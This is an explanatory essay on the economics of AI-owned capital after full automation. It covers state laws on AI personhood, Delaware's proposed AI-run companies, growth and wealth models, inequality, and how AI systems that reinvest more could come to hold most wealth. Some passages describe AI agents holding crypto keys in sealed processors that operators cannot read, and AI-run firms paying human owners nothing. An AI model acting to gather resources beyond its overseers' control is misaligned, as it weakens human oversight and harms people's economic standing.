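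In the model by Growiec and colleagues, AI-owned capital affects people's incomes in the same way as foreign-owned capital. If a country's capital earns $100 billion before tax and its people own 70 per cent of it, they receive $70 billion, whether AI systems or foreign investors own the rest. As long as the AI systems respect human property, the result is a *dual human–AI economy*, in which humans and AI systems each own and accumulate capital.

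### What the law allows

AI systems are not legal persons under American law, according to AI Frontiers. They cannot own property in their own right. The law treats them as things that people and companies make, sell and use, but it has not settled whether they are products, services or something else. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted such laws.

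The Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), as filed, defines "person" in the state's code to include a corporation, firm, company or association, but not artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or any type of machine. The enacted version, which became law in April 2026, has the same exclusions, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *HB 849*. This definition leaves a gap, because a company remains a person whoever runs it. AI Frontiers notes that none of the four state laws settles whether an AI system may run a corporation.

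The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, as introduced, would close much of this gap by barring AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any property, including financial accounts and digital assets. It would also bar them from serving as officers, directors or managers of a company. It would attribute any assets an AI system generated or managed to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. If a parent company deliberately left an AI subsidiary with too little money to pay for the harm it caused, an injured person could seek compensation from the parent.

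The ban on "controlling" property goes further than a ban on owning it, but it would be hard to enforce. A human director could approve every proposal an AI system made, and the company's records would show only human decisions.

KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) describes a similar Missouri bill that would prevent AI systems from owning property or managing a company. The state's chamber of commerce objected that the bill's unclear definitions could lead to lawsuits against businesses that develop AI tools.

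State bills that would deny AI legal status mainly address concerns other than AI systems becoming wealthy. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill, which passed the House 94 to 2, wanted to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. Washington's bill would deny legal status to AI along with weather, atmospheric gases and astronomical objects. The article criticises the bills because none expires or requires a review as the science develops. Legislators can still repeal such laws, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, has challenged Utah's in court.

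Gervais and Nay (2023) argue in *Ensuring AI-run businesses follow the law* that an AI system could already operate through an ordinary limited liability company (LLC). Several US states do not require humans to oversee an LLC's operations, and in some an LLC can exist without any members, as its owners are called, for example after they have all died. An AI system might keep running such a company with no human owner. American courts generally apply the law of a company's home state to its internal affairs, so one permissive state could be enough for AI-run companies to operate nationwide.

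Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, repeat the claim that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents an AI agent from operating a company. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, was more cautious about her own state's rules, according to Government Technology. She thought an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies but probably could not start an LLC, because the rules contain various "human touches". Gervais and Nay also accept that legislators probably were not thinking of AI when they wrote the LLC laws, so a court might refuse to read them as allowing an AI agent to operate a company.

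A trust offers an AI system even less independence. The trustee owns property on behalf of someone else, so an AI system that cannot own property cannot be the trustee. Xu writes that AI agents using shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries.

### Delaware's proposal for companies run by AI

Delaware has the most developed proposal to change this. Its draft bill, *HB re Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandbox Company* (2026), would create an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and test it in a regulatory sandbox, a trial under official supervision. According to the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), state legislators can consider the bill when they return in January 2027. Delaware's decision matters because 68 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had their legal home there in 2022.

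An AIC could own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, with an AI agent as its manager and no directors or employees. It would have a single member, a person or another company, who would provide its capital and, according to *« Aucun humain aux commandes »*, receive its profits. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* adds that the member would not be liable for the AIC's debts unless the member had left it short of capital or used it to break the law or commit fraud. An AIC could do any lawful business except banking. The AI agent would have to keep a log of its activities, and the AIC would have to tell prospective business partners that they were dealing with an autonomous entity. The scheme would expire after 36 months unless the state extended it.

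An AIC's profits would go to its member, so its property would not automatically be AI-owned capital. Much would depend on who decided when to pay out the profits. If the AI agent could reinvest all of them and the member could not object, the member would have even less control than the shareholders in Korinek's comparison. The agent would be closer to a hired manager if the member could replace it or withdraw the money at any time.

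Limited liability may also discourage owners from leaving money in such companies. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI entities cost so little to create that owners can divide their business among many of them. If an owner splits a delivery business into 1,000 companies with $1,000 each, the group has $1 million, but a person injured by one company's vehicle can collect only $1,000. Zucca concludes that a minimum capital requirement for each company would be ineffective. Such an owner has a reason to withdraw profits as they arrive, so a country could have millions of AI-run companies that can legally own property but hold almost none.

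Liability is also the main argument for giving AI entities property. The proposal's sponsors wrote in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity would establish who can be held responsible and made to pay damages. Hadfield and Koh write that if people are to sue an AI agent itself, the agent needs assets in its own name and under its control that a court can seize. Making AI systems legally accountable in this way would therefore mean letting at least some of them hold wealth. According to AI Frontiers, the scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for giving AI systems property and contract rights partly on these grounds.

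Critics expect the proposal to protect humans who own AI companies. James Comer, who chairs the US House oversight committee, wrote to Delaware's governor that AICs could shield powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless actions. In TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, the law professor Andrew Baker says the most likely result is "an overly generous liability shield". Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the state is trying to define who is liable, according to WHYY.

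Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that an AIC would in practice give its AI agent the rights of a corporation, and that almost any right granted to AI could disempower humans step by step. They want the law to require human control over AI systems.

### What AI agents hold and earn today

In practice, AI agents spend money that belongs to people. Xu wrote in February 2026 that an agent cannot own assets or receive payments directly, because a human always holds the bank account, the legal identity or the cryptographic keys.

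Cryptocurrency could let an AI system control money without legally owning it. Anyone who has the private key to a digital wallet, a long secret number, can spend the money in it without showing identity papers. If an AI system were the only holder of the key, only it could spend the money. At present, however, whoever runs the computer may be able to read the key. Xu's proposal therefore includes sealed areas inside processors that keep keys secret while the AI system uses them, though the operator could still switch the computer off.

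Wallets would also suit the small payments agents might make. Xu gives $0.001 as a possible price for one answer from an AI model. Ordinary payment processors charge at least $0.30 per transaction, so an agent that used them would lose money on every sale. Even without those fees, it would need to sell about 20,000 answers a day to cover the $7,300 yearly cost in the earlier example. Xu describes a design in which agents use their earnings to pay for their own computing power and electricity, but he offers no results from agents that have done so.

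Claw Times, a website that covers AI agents, lists payment systems from Ant Group, Coinbase and OKX that agents can already use to make transactions. It contrasts them with Manfred, an agent associated with a business called ClawBank, and claims that Manfred's LLC "belongs to the agent". According to AI Frontiers, an AI system cannot legally own a company, so this claim is best read as promotion. The article also reports a claim that Manfred can transact in more than 30 cryptocurrencies, but that does not show that it can trade profitably.

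Test results are more modest and already old. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2024 test in which the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33 per cent better than guessing on questions about economic strategy. In a study published in 2025, almost all the models did barely better than guessing when asked how a firm could maximise its profit. Hadfield and Koh warn that such findings may not hold for later models. Answering exam questions is also different from running a business.

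Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has proposed a more direct test, which Hadfield and Koh quote. An AI agent would receive $100,000 and have a few months to make $1 million on an online retail platform. The $1 million would count as the agent's own earnings only if it was left over after paying for stock, advertising, computing power and any human help. Even then, the profit would normally go to the person who supplied the $100,000.

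## How much capital humans need to live on once machines do the work

A person with no wage and no support from the state or relatives has to live on property. How much they need depends on its return, which is its yearly income as a fraction of its value. At a return of 5 per cent, $100,000 brings in $5,000 a year, and at 20 per cent, $20,000. Full automation could push returns well above today's, because it would end the shortage of workers that holds them down. People could then live on less wealth than they would need now, but those with no wealth would earn no return.

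### Why returns fall while production needs people

As long as people have to operate capital, each addition to it is less useful than the last. In their survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek write output as

Y = [(A · K)^ρ + (B · L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is capital, L is labour, and A and B measure how productive each is. The number ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. It is negative if they are gross complements and positive if they are gross substitutes, and studies have generally found it to be well below zero. If ρ is −1, and A, B and L are all 1, accumulating capital has these effects:

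| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Return on one more unit of capital | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1% | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.01% | 0.98 |

When capital grows 99-fold, output slightly less than doubles. Workers' income rises by more than output does, so the owners' total income falls, from 0.25 to about 0.01. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with Dwarkesh Patel, Philip Trammell compares the owners to people who own every oasis in a desert. Each can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before.

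In practice, savers stop adding capital long before the return falls to 0.01 per cent. Output per person has kept growing because better technology has made each worker more productive, which raises B and creates profitable uses for new capital.

### When capital can replace the workers too

Now suppose robots and AI can do everything the workers did. A factory has $35 million of buildings and equipment and $65 million of robots to run them, and it earns $20 million a year. An investor who builds a second one earns another $20 million, because he does not have to find any workers for it. The return is still 20 per cent, and it would be the same for the hundredth factory. Output is then proportional to capital:

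Y = A · K

In this *AK economy*, K now includes the robots and A is fixed, at 0.2 in this example. If the owners reinvest half their income and nothing wears out, capital and output both grow by 10 per cent a year (half of 20 per cent) and double about every seven years. Trammell and Korinek give the general rule that growth equals the fraction of income saved multiplied by A. Saving more therefore raises growth permanently, whereas in the earlier economy it raised growth only until returns fell.

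The first model assumes that production always needs people. Machines can replace the workers only if they can do every task or make a close substitute for everything people make. An AK economy also requires that producers can get more of every other input to machines, from copper to electricity, without its unit cost rising.

That last condition couldn't hold forever in any economy, but it might hold approximately for a long time. Trammell and Patel estimate that about 5 per cent of world income goes to natural resources. If that share stayed constant, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula used earlier, a thousandfold increase in capital would lower the return only from 20 per cent to about 14 per cent. But they expect the share to approach 100 per cent once solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

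In Robin Hanson's early growth model of machine intelligence, computers first raise wages by making people more productive in the jobs they still do. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices. The economy grows at least ten times faster than before, but the number of intelligent machines grows even faster, so average consumption per mind falls. Humans who own part of the capital would still gain, as in his account of uploads.

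### RAND's simulation of an economy with AI agents

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, puts numbers on a transition of this kind. It compares a "Tool World", where AI only helps people work, with an "Agent World", where AI agents can replace workers and researchers and can make more of themselves. Output in Agent World is

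Y = Kᵅ · [A · (Lₕ + ω · Lₘ)]¹⁻ᵅ

Lₕ is the number of human workers, Lₘ is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people one agent can replace, between 1 and 10. The number of agents depends on how much computing hardware the economy has bought, and the price of hardware falls 15 per cent a year until it reaches 1 per cent of its 2025 level. From a date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper hardware also lets each unit support more agents. The agents also do research, which raises A.

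Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random. The economy grew by an average of 5.8 per cent a year in Agent World, 2.0 per cent in Tool World and 1.8 per cent with no AI. By 2045 output in Agent World was on average 3.7 times its level without AI, though a few explosive runs pull that average up. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6 per cent, which would make output only about 1.7 times as high as without AI. The results depend most on how many agents a unit of hardware can support. Sytsma allows a thousandfold range for this number and has no direct evidence to narrow it. The model leaves out explicit limits on energy and assumes that the agents work safely for people.

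The report gives no results for human income and notes that the returns from AI labour might go to the AI systems. But its formula implies that with α at 0.35, humans and agents together earn 65 per cent of output, divided according to how much work they do. If the agents do nine times as much work as people, human wages come to 6.5 per cent of output. In an economy 3.7 times as large, people would then earn about 63 per cent less from work than they would without AI. In an economy of that size, people would earn less than without AI whenever the agents did more than 2.7 times as much work as people.

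The rest of the income would go to whoever controls the agents and the other capital. If humans owned all of this capital in equal shares, everyone would be 3.7 times as rich as without AI, despite the lower wages. Someone with no capital would lose almost two thirds of their income in the same economy.

### How close capital is to reproducing itself

An assembly line where robots build robots does not make an AK economy if people still mine the copper and make the parts. Suppose a $100,000 robot takes $10,000 of labour to assemble and contains $60,000 of parts, and half the price of the parts goes to wages at the suppliers. The robot's price then includes $40,000 of labour, and automating assembly removes only a quarter of that. A measure of how close capital is to reproducing itself therefore has to count wages throughout the supply chain.

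Trammell discussed how to measure this on Forethought's podcast. His essay with Patel gives no single figure but offers several indirect signs that labour was still essential in the period the data cover. If capital could already multiply without people, each technical advance that sped up its reproduction would permanently raise the growth rate. Instead, growth in the most advanced economies has been roughly steady for centuries. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017 also found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

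Inventors' choices support the same conclusion. If a firm had 100 workers and 1,000 robots that did the same job, making the robots 1 per cent more efficient would be worth ten times as much as doing the same for the workers. Inventors would then concentrate on improving machines' efficiency. At present, most innovation still aims to save labour.

However, capital's share of income, which has historically stayed between 20 and 40 per cent in rich countries, has recently reached 44 per cent in American business outside farming. The share for the American economy as a whole is lower and has changed less. These indicators describe the past, and most of the evidence on substitution predates current AI systems. They show that the AK economy does not yet exist, but they would give little warning if machines quickly learned the last few essential tasks.

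### The wealth a person needs

Suppose someone with wealth W spends s this year and his living costs rise by a fraction g each year. After a year his wealth has earned a return r and he has W(1 + r) − s left. His costs are now (1 + g) times as high, so his wealth must have grown at least as much if he is to continue forever:

W(1 + r) − s ≥ W(1 + g)

This simplifies to the *self-support condition*:

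W ≥ s/(r − g)

The return must be higher than the growth of costs, or no amount is enough. For a person who needs $20,000 in the first year, the condition gives:

| Return | Growth of living costs | Wealth needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $400,000 |
| 20% | 0% | $100,000 |
| 10% | 4% | $333,000 |
| 10% | 9% | $2,000,000 |

In the third case, $333,000 earns about $33,300. The person spends $20,000 and reinvests $13,300, so his wealth grows by 4 per cent, as fast as his costs. The last case shows that a high return may not help if AI demand for land and energy pushes up living costs at nearly the same rate.

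Higher returns reduce the wealth a person needs, but someone who falls short by the same proportion runs out of money sooner. With constant costs and a return of 5 per cent, a person with $300,000, three quarters of the required wealth, runs out after about 28 years. At 20 per cent, three quarters of the requirement is $75,000, which lasts less than eight years because each dollar withdrawn from savings forgoes more growth.

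The formula also assumes a steady return. If a person with exactly $100,000 loses half of it in a crash, the remaining $50,000 will last less than four years, even if the return immediately recovers to 20 per cent. Anyone whose investments can lose value therefore needs more than the formula gives. The return used in the formula should be the return after taxes, fees and wear on machines.

### More people, less wealth each

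Wealth that can support one person forever may not support all their descendants. If a family grows by a fraction n each year, its total costs grow by roughly g + n, so each founding member needs about s/(r − g − n). With first-year costs of $20,000 per person (s), a return of 10 per cent (r), costs per person growing at 4 per cent (g) and the family growing at 1 per cent (n), each founder needs about $400,000, compared with $333,000 if the family did not grow.

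If the same family grew by 6 per cent a year, about the pace of the Hutterite families in Hanson's example, its total costs would grow faster than its wealth, however much it started with. Few families grow nearly that fast, so at high returns population growth is a minor problem for people who already own enough. It matters more when returns are low. At a return of 5 per cent with constant living costs, a family that grows by 1 per cent a year needs $500,000 instead of $400,000.

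Splitting wealth among several children matters less today because each child can grow up to earn wages. After full automation, what a child can live on depends on the parents' wealth per child and how much of it they pass on. Parents with $800,000 who leave everything to two children give each the $400,000 needed to live on at a 5 per cent return. With four children, each would receive $200,000, half of what they need.

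### Whether high returns would last

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that capital will crowd out labour as completely as Trammell and Patel suggest. He argues that labour's share of income can reach zero only if machines become perfect substitutes for people or capital keeps growing faster than labour without limit. The second requires capital to earn enough, however much of it accumulates, to cover depreciation and reward savers for waiting.

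Rapid progress in AI makes this harder, because each new generation of hardware makes the last one obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year. If savers also want a 3 per cent return for waiting, capital has to keep earning 33 per cent a year before depreciation, or accumulation stops. Capital might by then receive 70 or 80 per cent of income, but workers would still receive the rest.

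Depreciation matters just as much to someone living on capital. If machines earn 35 per cent a year but lose 30 per cent of their value, their owner can spend only 5 per cent a year without depleting his capital. To live on $20,000 a year he needs $400,000, rather than the $57,000 he would need if the machines kept their value. But hardware becomes obsolete because the same money now buys something better. Savers who replace their machines get more computing power each time, so obsolescence does not by itself prevent capital from growing.

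Albrecht's outcome would be better for people who depend on wages, while the AK economy would be better for people who own capital. When accumulation stops in Albrecht's model, savers earn only the 3 to 5 per cent they require to postpone spending, so a person would need $400,000 to $667,000 to live on capital alone. Most people would not need that much, because they could still earn wages. In an AK economy with a return of 20 per cent, $100,000 would be enough, but people without it might have no wages to live on.

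His objection is strongest against the prediction that labour's share will reach zero. It is less reassuring about wages if machines are perfect substitutes for workers, a case he largely sets aside. Capital might then stop accumulating while still finite, but competition from machines would already have pushed wages down to what a machine costs. Trammell and Patel have since clarified that by full automation they mean machines can make every good or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work in such an economy, perhaps for very high wages. The two sides therefore disagree more about the human share of total income than about how much income people would have.

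### What people own now

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. No return on capital would be high enough to support them. Trammell and Ho, in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, warn that if AGI takes people's jobs, those with little savings by then would be unable to support themselves.

Many people's main asset is a home, and property makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. The median American house costs about $411,000, which is just enough to produce $20,000 a year if the owner has no mortgage, sells the house and earns a 5 per cent return on the money. But Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is one of the worst assets for profiting from automation, because it plays no part in making computers, robots or energy. The very rich might bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach, but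 they would have no use for a million family homes around Kansas City.

Land might become valuable, but an ordinary house comes with little of it. The price of the median house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. A house buyer pays mostly for the building, which wears out, and for closeness to other people, which may be worth less once nobody has to live near a job.

Higher returns reduce the capital a person needs to live on, but they could also lower the price of a house. A house that saves its owner $20,000 a year in rent is worth about $400,000 to investors who can earn 5 per cent elsewhere, but only $100,000 to those who can earn 20 per cent. An owner who sold the house to live on the proceeds would therefore still receive $20,000 a year, and he would have to find somewhere else to live. The house is more useful if he stays in it. If living there reduced his remaining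 costs to $12,000 a year, he would need $60,000 of other capital at a return of 20 per cent.

Company shares are a better claim on an automated economy, but few people own many of them. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans held none. In 2023 the richest 1 per cent held 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares that American households owned, and the poorer half held 1 per cent.

Small savers cannot afford to invest directly in some of the most promising companies. Private companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange, held 8 per cent of American corporate capital in 2000 and now hold 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel attribute the rise mainly to the growing value of technology that outsiders cannot easily assess. A saver with $1,000 cannot pay experts to examine a start-up's secret designs, as a large investor can. Small savers can own a little of this capital indirectly, through public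 companies that hold stakes in private ones, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. But if wealth became concentrated enough, new companies would have little reason to raise money from the public.

### Why the gap between people could widen

Economists often summarise inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If capital earned all the income and everyone held the same mix of capital, the income figure would rise to 0.75. Because ownership of companies is much more concentrated than wealth as a whole, Trammell and Patel suggest that it could reach about 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

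It would stay at that level only if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same fraction and earned the same return. The rich have tended to save more, and they often earn more on what they save. Between 1980 and 2010, the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones. Thomas Piketty, whose theory of inequality Trammell and Patel adapt, thought this was because the largest endowments could hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments.

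Differences in saving rates compound over time. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 20 per cent a year, but one reinvests half its income and the other reinvests nine tenths. Their wealth grows by 10 and 18 per cent a year. After 50 years the thriftier family owns about 97 per cent of their combined wealth. The other family is about 117 times as rich as it was at the start and, if prices have not changed, can consume 117 times as much, so the widening gap has not hurt it. The same arithmetic would apply if the thriftier saver were an AI system, but a family that started with no capital would still have none.

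In the past, wealth gaps between people who saved more and people who saved less tended to shrink, because more capital meant lower returns and higher wages. New entrepreneurs also overtook the owners of old fortunes. Trammell and Patel expect both effects to fade, the second because the entrepreneurs will be AI systems, which their owners can leave to heirs. They argue that almost everything will eventually belong to those who started richest, saved the most and took the right amount of risk.

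The Kelly rule, a formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over a long series of bets, gives roughly the right amount of risk here. Suppose an investment has an even chance of tripling the stake or losing it. Someone who puts in everything each time has a 97 per cent chance of ruin within five rounds. Someone who follows the Kelly rule stakes a quarter of their wealth each round, and that wealth grows by about 6 per cent a round in the long run. Even this may be too risky for a person with barely enough to live on.

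*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports a less extreme result. In its simulation, some households earn persistently higher returns than others, as real households do, and wealth concentrates until the richest 1 per cent own about 24 per cent of it. Concentration then levels off, partly because poorer newcomers replace people who die and partly because workers keep buying shares out of their wages. Full automation would remove the second restraint.

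Poor countries could face the same problem as poor families. For about 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, by importing equipment and methods that made their plentiful labour more productive. Trammell and Patel argue that if labour no longer matters much, countries' relative incomes will depend on how much capital they started with. Oil or minerals would help a few poor countries, but these resources account for only 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own about half the natural resources of a country like South Africa. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that pays foreigners for its AI, foreigners end up owning about 70 per cent of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the payments grow with automation.

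Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global progressive tax on capital could keep inequality in check. Albrecht replies that such a tax would lower wages.

### How automation can impoverish the next generation

Young people today usually start with little capital and buy it gradually out of their wages. Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff showed in 2012 how smart machines could interrupt this. In their model, the machines replace young, unskilled workers but raise the income of older people, who own capital and skills. The young earn less, so they save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation then starts work in an economy with less capital and earns even lower wages as a result.

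In a simplified example, suppose each generation of workers uses only the capital that the previous generation saved, everyone saves the same fraction of pay, and halving capital cuts wages by about a fifth. Wages are $50,000 until machines halve them. The first generation affected earns $25,000 and saves half as much as its parents did, so the second has half as much capital to work with and earns about $19,800. The third earns $18,400, and wages eventually settle near $17,700. Although technology has improved, everyone born after the change earns less from work than the people who were young before it.

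The older generation earns more from the machines, and if it left the extra income to its children, they could be better off than before. Sachs and Kotlikoff found that a government could also make every generation better off by transferring enough from the winners to the young. Without such bequests or transfers, better technology can lower the living standard of later generations, even if no AI system owns anything.

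In a fully automated economy, young people would acquire almost all their capital by inheriting it rather than by saving from wages. The age at which they inherited would then matter a great deal. At a return of 20 per cent, $10,000 grows to about $2.4 million in 30 years, so someone who inherits at 60 might live in poverty until then and be rich in old age. Trammell and Patel expect parents to respond by passing on wealth earlier. They also expect more families to put their money in trusts that stop heirs from spending it quickly, because a family that spent its capital could probably never earn it back.

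### Why buying AI shares is only partial insurance

As a precaution, people could buy shares in AI companies before AI replaces their jobs, since the shares should pay more if wages fall. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) examines how well this would work. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline. He warns in the preface that one proposition, about households that would block AI development, is incorrect as written. The results on share prices do not rely on it.

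In the model's main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by half but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so they consume 25 per cent less than before. Total dividends also rise by half, and AI companies' share of them rises from 15 to 32 per cent, so a holder of AI stock receives 3.2 times as much in dividends as before. The stock is valuable as insurance because it pays more when households need the money.

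The insurance is also expensive. If investors put the chance of such a leap at 1 per cent a year, AI shares cost about 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares about 13.3 times. A family that lives on $50,000 of wages and expects to lose a quarter of that would need about $150,000 of AI shares, paying about $5,700 a year before the leap, to make up the $12,500 loss. A family that could afford this would already have much of what it needed to live on capital.

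Even a wealthy household could not insure itself fully, because founders and early investors hold much of the AI capital privately, and some of the companies that will displace workers may not exist yet. In Chen's model, if households could trade all of this capital, they could cover the whole loss, and most of the extra price of AI shares would disappear.

The size of the loss is an assumption of the model. If the leap doubled total consumption instead, halving households' share would leave their consumption unchanged, and they would have nothing to insure against. The extra price of AI shares is also weak evidence that investors fear losing their jobs, because shares in fast-growing companies are expensive for many other reasons.

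## How reinvestment shrinks the human share of wealth

AI systems that own capital would hold a growing share of the world's wealth if they reinvested more of their income than people did. People could still become richer, like the slower-saving family in the earlier example. People would become poorer in absolute terms only if they spent more than their capital earned, the things they need became more expensive, or someone diverted output that would have reached them.

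### The arithmetic of the share

Suppose humans and AI systems live entirely on capital and earn the same return r, after replacing worn-out machines. If humans reinvest a fraction sₕ of their income, their wealth grows at r × sₕ a year. If AI systems reinvest a fraction sₐ, theirs grows at r × sₐ. The ratio of AI wealth to human wealth therefore grows at

r × (sₐ − sₕ)

Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year, AI systems start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest all their income, and humans reinvest half of theirs. AI wealth then grows by 10 per cent a year and human wealth by 5 per cent, so the ratio of AI to human wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The ratio starts at 1 to 99, so with continuous compounding the AI systems catch up after ln 99 ÷ 0.05, or about 92 years. By then, human wealth is 99 times as large as at the start.

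| Year | Human share of wealth | Human wealth, as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1 |
| 46 | 91% | 10 |
| 92 | 50% | 99 |
| 138 | 9% | 990 |
| 184 | 1% | 9,900 |

Humans in this example spend 5 per cent of their wealth each year, so their spending rises as fast as their wealth. A family that spent $20,000 in the first year could spend about $2 million in year 92, at constant prices. But the return can stay at 10 per cent only in an AK economy. By year 184, total wealth would be about a million times its starting level, and shortages of energy and materials would probably have lowered the return long before then.

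The dates depend heavily on how much more of their income AI systems save than humans do. If humans reinvested 90 per cent of their income, AI systems would need about 460 years to catch up.

A few thrifty humans would also change the outcome. Suppose 1 per cent of human wealth belongs to people or endowments that reinvest everything. Their wealth starts out about equal to that of the AI systems and grows just as fast, so the human share levels off near 50 per cent instead of falling towards zero. Nearly all of that share would belong to the people and endowments that reinvested.

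### If AI systems also earn a higher return

If AI systems earn 15 per cent while humans still earn 10 per cent and reinvest half, AI wealth grows by 15 per cent a year and human wealth by 5 per cent. The AI systems then catch up in 46 years, when human wealth has grown only tenfold. If the AI return is 20 per cent and human wealth still grows by 5 per cent a year, they catch up in 31 years, when human wealth has grown less than fivefold.

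Humans would become poorer if competition from AI investors lowered the return on human wealth below the share of it that humans spend each year. If the return fell to 3 per cent and humans kept spending 5 per cent, their wealth would halve about every 35 years.

People could hire AI systems to invest for them, so a lasting gap in returns needs an explanation. The forum essay *If all invested dollars are managed by agents* describes a scenario in which everyone with money tells the same powerful AI to earn the highest possible return. Some investors get ahead through early luck. The fastest-growing business then buys its way into one industry after another, because an AI-run company can copy its managers and does not become sloppy as it grows. Companies that develop AI would have a further advantage because they could use each new system first.

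The essay isn't based on a model. In its account, small investors still become richer in absolute terms, because "every dollar invested had returns". A company that expands by merger often pays with its own shares, so the owners of the businesses it absorbs keep a stake in its growth. A reader commenting on the essay worried that people with few shares would still end up under the power of those with many.

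### Market selection

Economists call the movement of wealth towards those who save most and invest best *market selection*. They first used the idea to defend the assumption that firms maximise profits, and later extended it to investors. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) explains the later argument, that irrational investors would lose their money to rational ones and stop mattering.

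A simple betting market shows how this works. Suppose a human and an AI system each have $100 and bet every year on whether the year will be wet or dry. They split the pot in proportion to how much each staked on the correct outcome. The true chance of a wet year is 50 per cent. The AI system knows this and stakes $50 on each outcome. The human thinks the chance is 60 per cent and stakes $60 on wet and $40 on dry.

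The human has about $109 and the AI system $91 after a wet year, compared with $89 and $111 after a dry one. The ratio of human to AI wealth rises by a fifth in each wet year and falls by a fifth in each dry one, so one wet year and one dry year together lower it by 4 per cent. The human's share grows in half the years but still tends to zero. An AI system that started with 1 per cent of the wealth would catch up with him in about 225 years.

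Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a single number for each trader, the survival index:

survival index = log β − I

Here β is the weight a trader gives to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's, and I measures how far his beliefs are from the truth. In the betting example, I is zero for the AI system and about 0.02 for the human, so the human's mistake has the same effect on his wealth as discounting the future by an extra 2 per cent a year. He would still win if his discount rate were lower than the AI system's by more than that 2 per cent.

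Consumption tends to zero for every trader whose index is below the highest. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006), traders' survival likewise depends only on their patience and beliefs, not on their attitude to risk.

This result requires complete markets, in which people can buy and sell a claim on every possible future event. Real markets are incomplete. A worker cannot sell a share of his future wages, for example, and small savers cannot buy into most private companies. Blume and Easley point out that the share of wealth held by investors with accurate beliefs can then shrink. If others are too optimistic about an asset, they may push its price so high that a well-informed investor prefers to spend his money now and saves too little to keep his share. An AI system with mistaken beliefs could displace better-informed humans in this way.

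Blume and Easley describe work by Dutta and Radner on firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm pays out any reserves above a certain level, so a long enough run of losses eventually bankrupts it. An AI-run company that never paid its human shareholders anything could therefore outlast one that maximised their expected dividends.

### When the less patient become poorer

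A standard rule in economics links patience to the growth of consumption:

growth of consumption = (r − impatience) ÷ γ

Impatience is the yearly rate at which a person discounts future wellbeing. γ is the percentage by which the value of one more dollar falls when a person's consumption rises by 1 per cent.

The rule follows from the choice between spending a dollar now and saving it. Saving earns r, but a person values later enjoyment less. If r exceeds his rate of impatience by 3 percentage points, he shifts spending into the future until an extra dollar is worth 3 per cent less to him each year. This requires his consumption to grow by 3 per cent a year if γ is 1, but by only 1 per cent if γ is 3.

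Suppose γ is 1, human impatience is 2 per cent and AI impatience is 0.5 per cent. In a growing economy with a return of 10 per cent, human consumption grows by 8 per cent a year and AI consumption by 9.5 per cent. The human share shrinks, but human consumption doubles about every nine years.

Suppose the economy has reached a physical limit and output no longer grows. Once AI systems own nearly everything, their consumption cannot grow either, so the return settles at 0.5 per cent, the rate at which they are content to keep consumption constant. Human consumption then changes by 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 per cent a year and halves about every 46 years. Human consumption grows 1.5 points a year slower than AI consumption in both economies, but humans become poorer only in the second.

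The proof in *The Market Organism* assumes that total output stays below a fixed ceiling, and Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if the ceiling rises too quickly.

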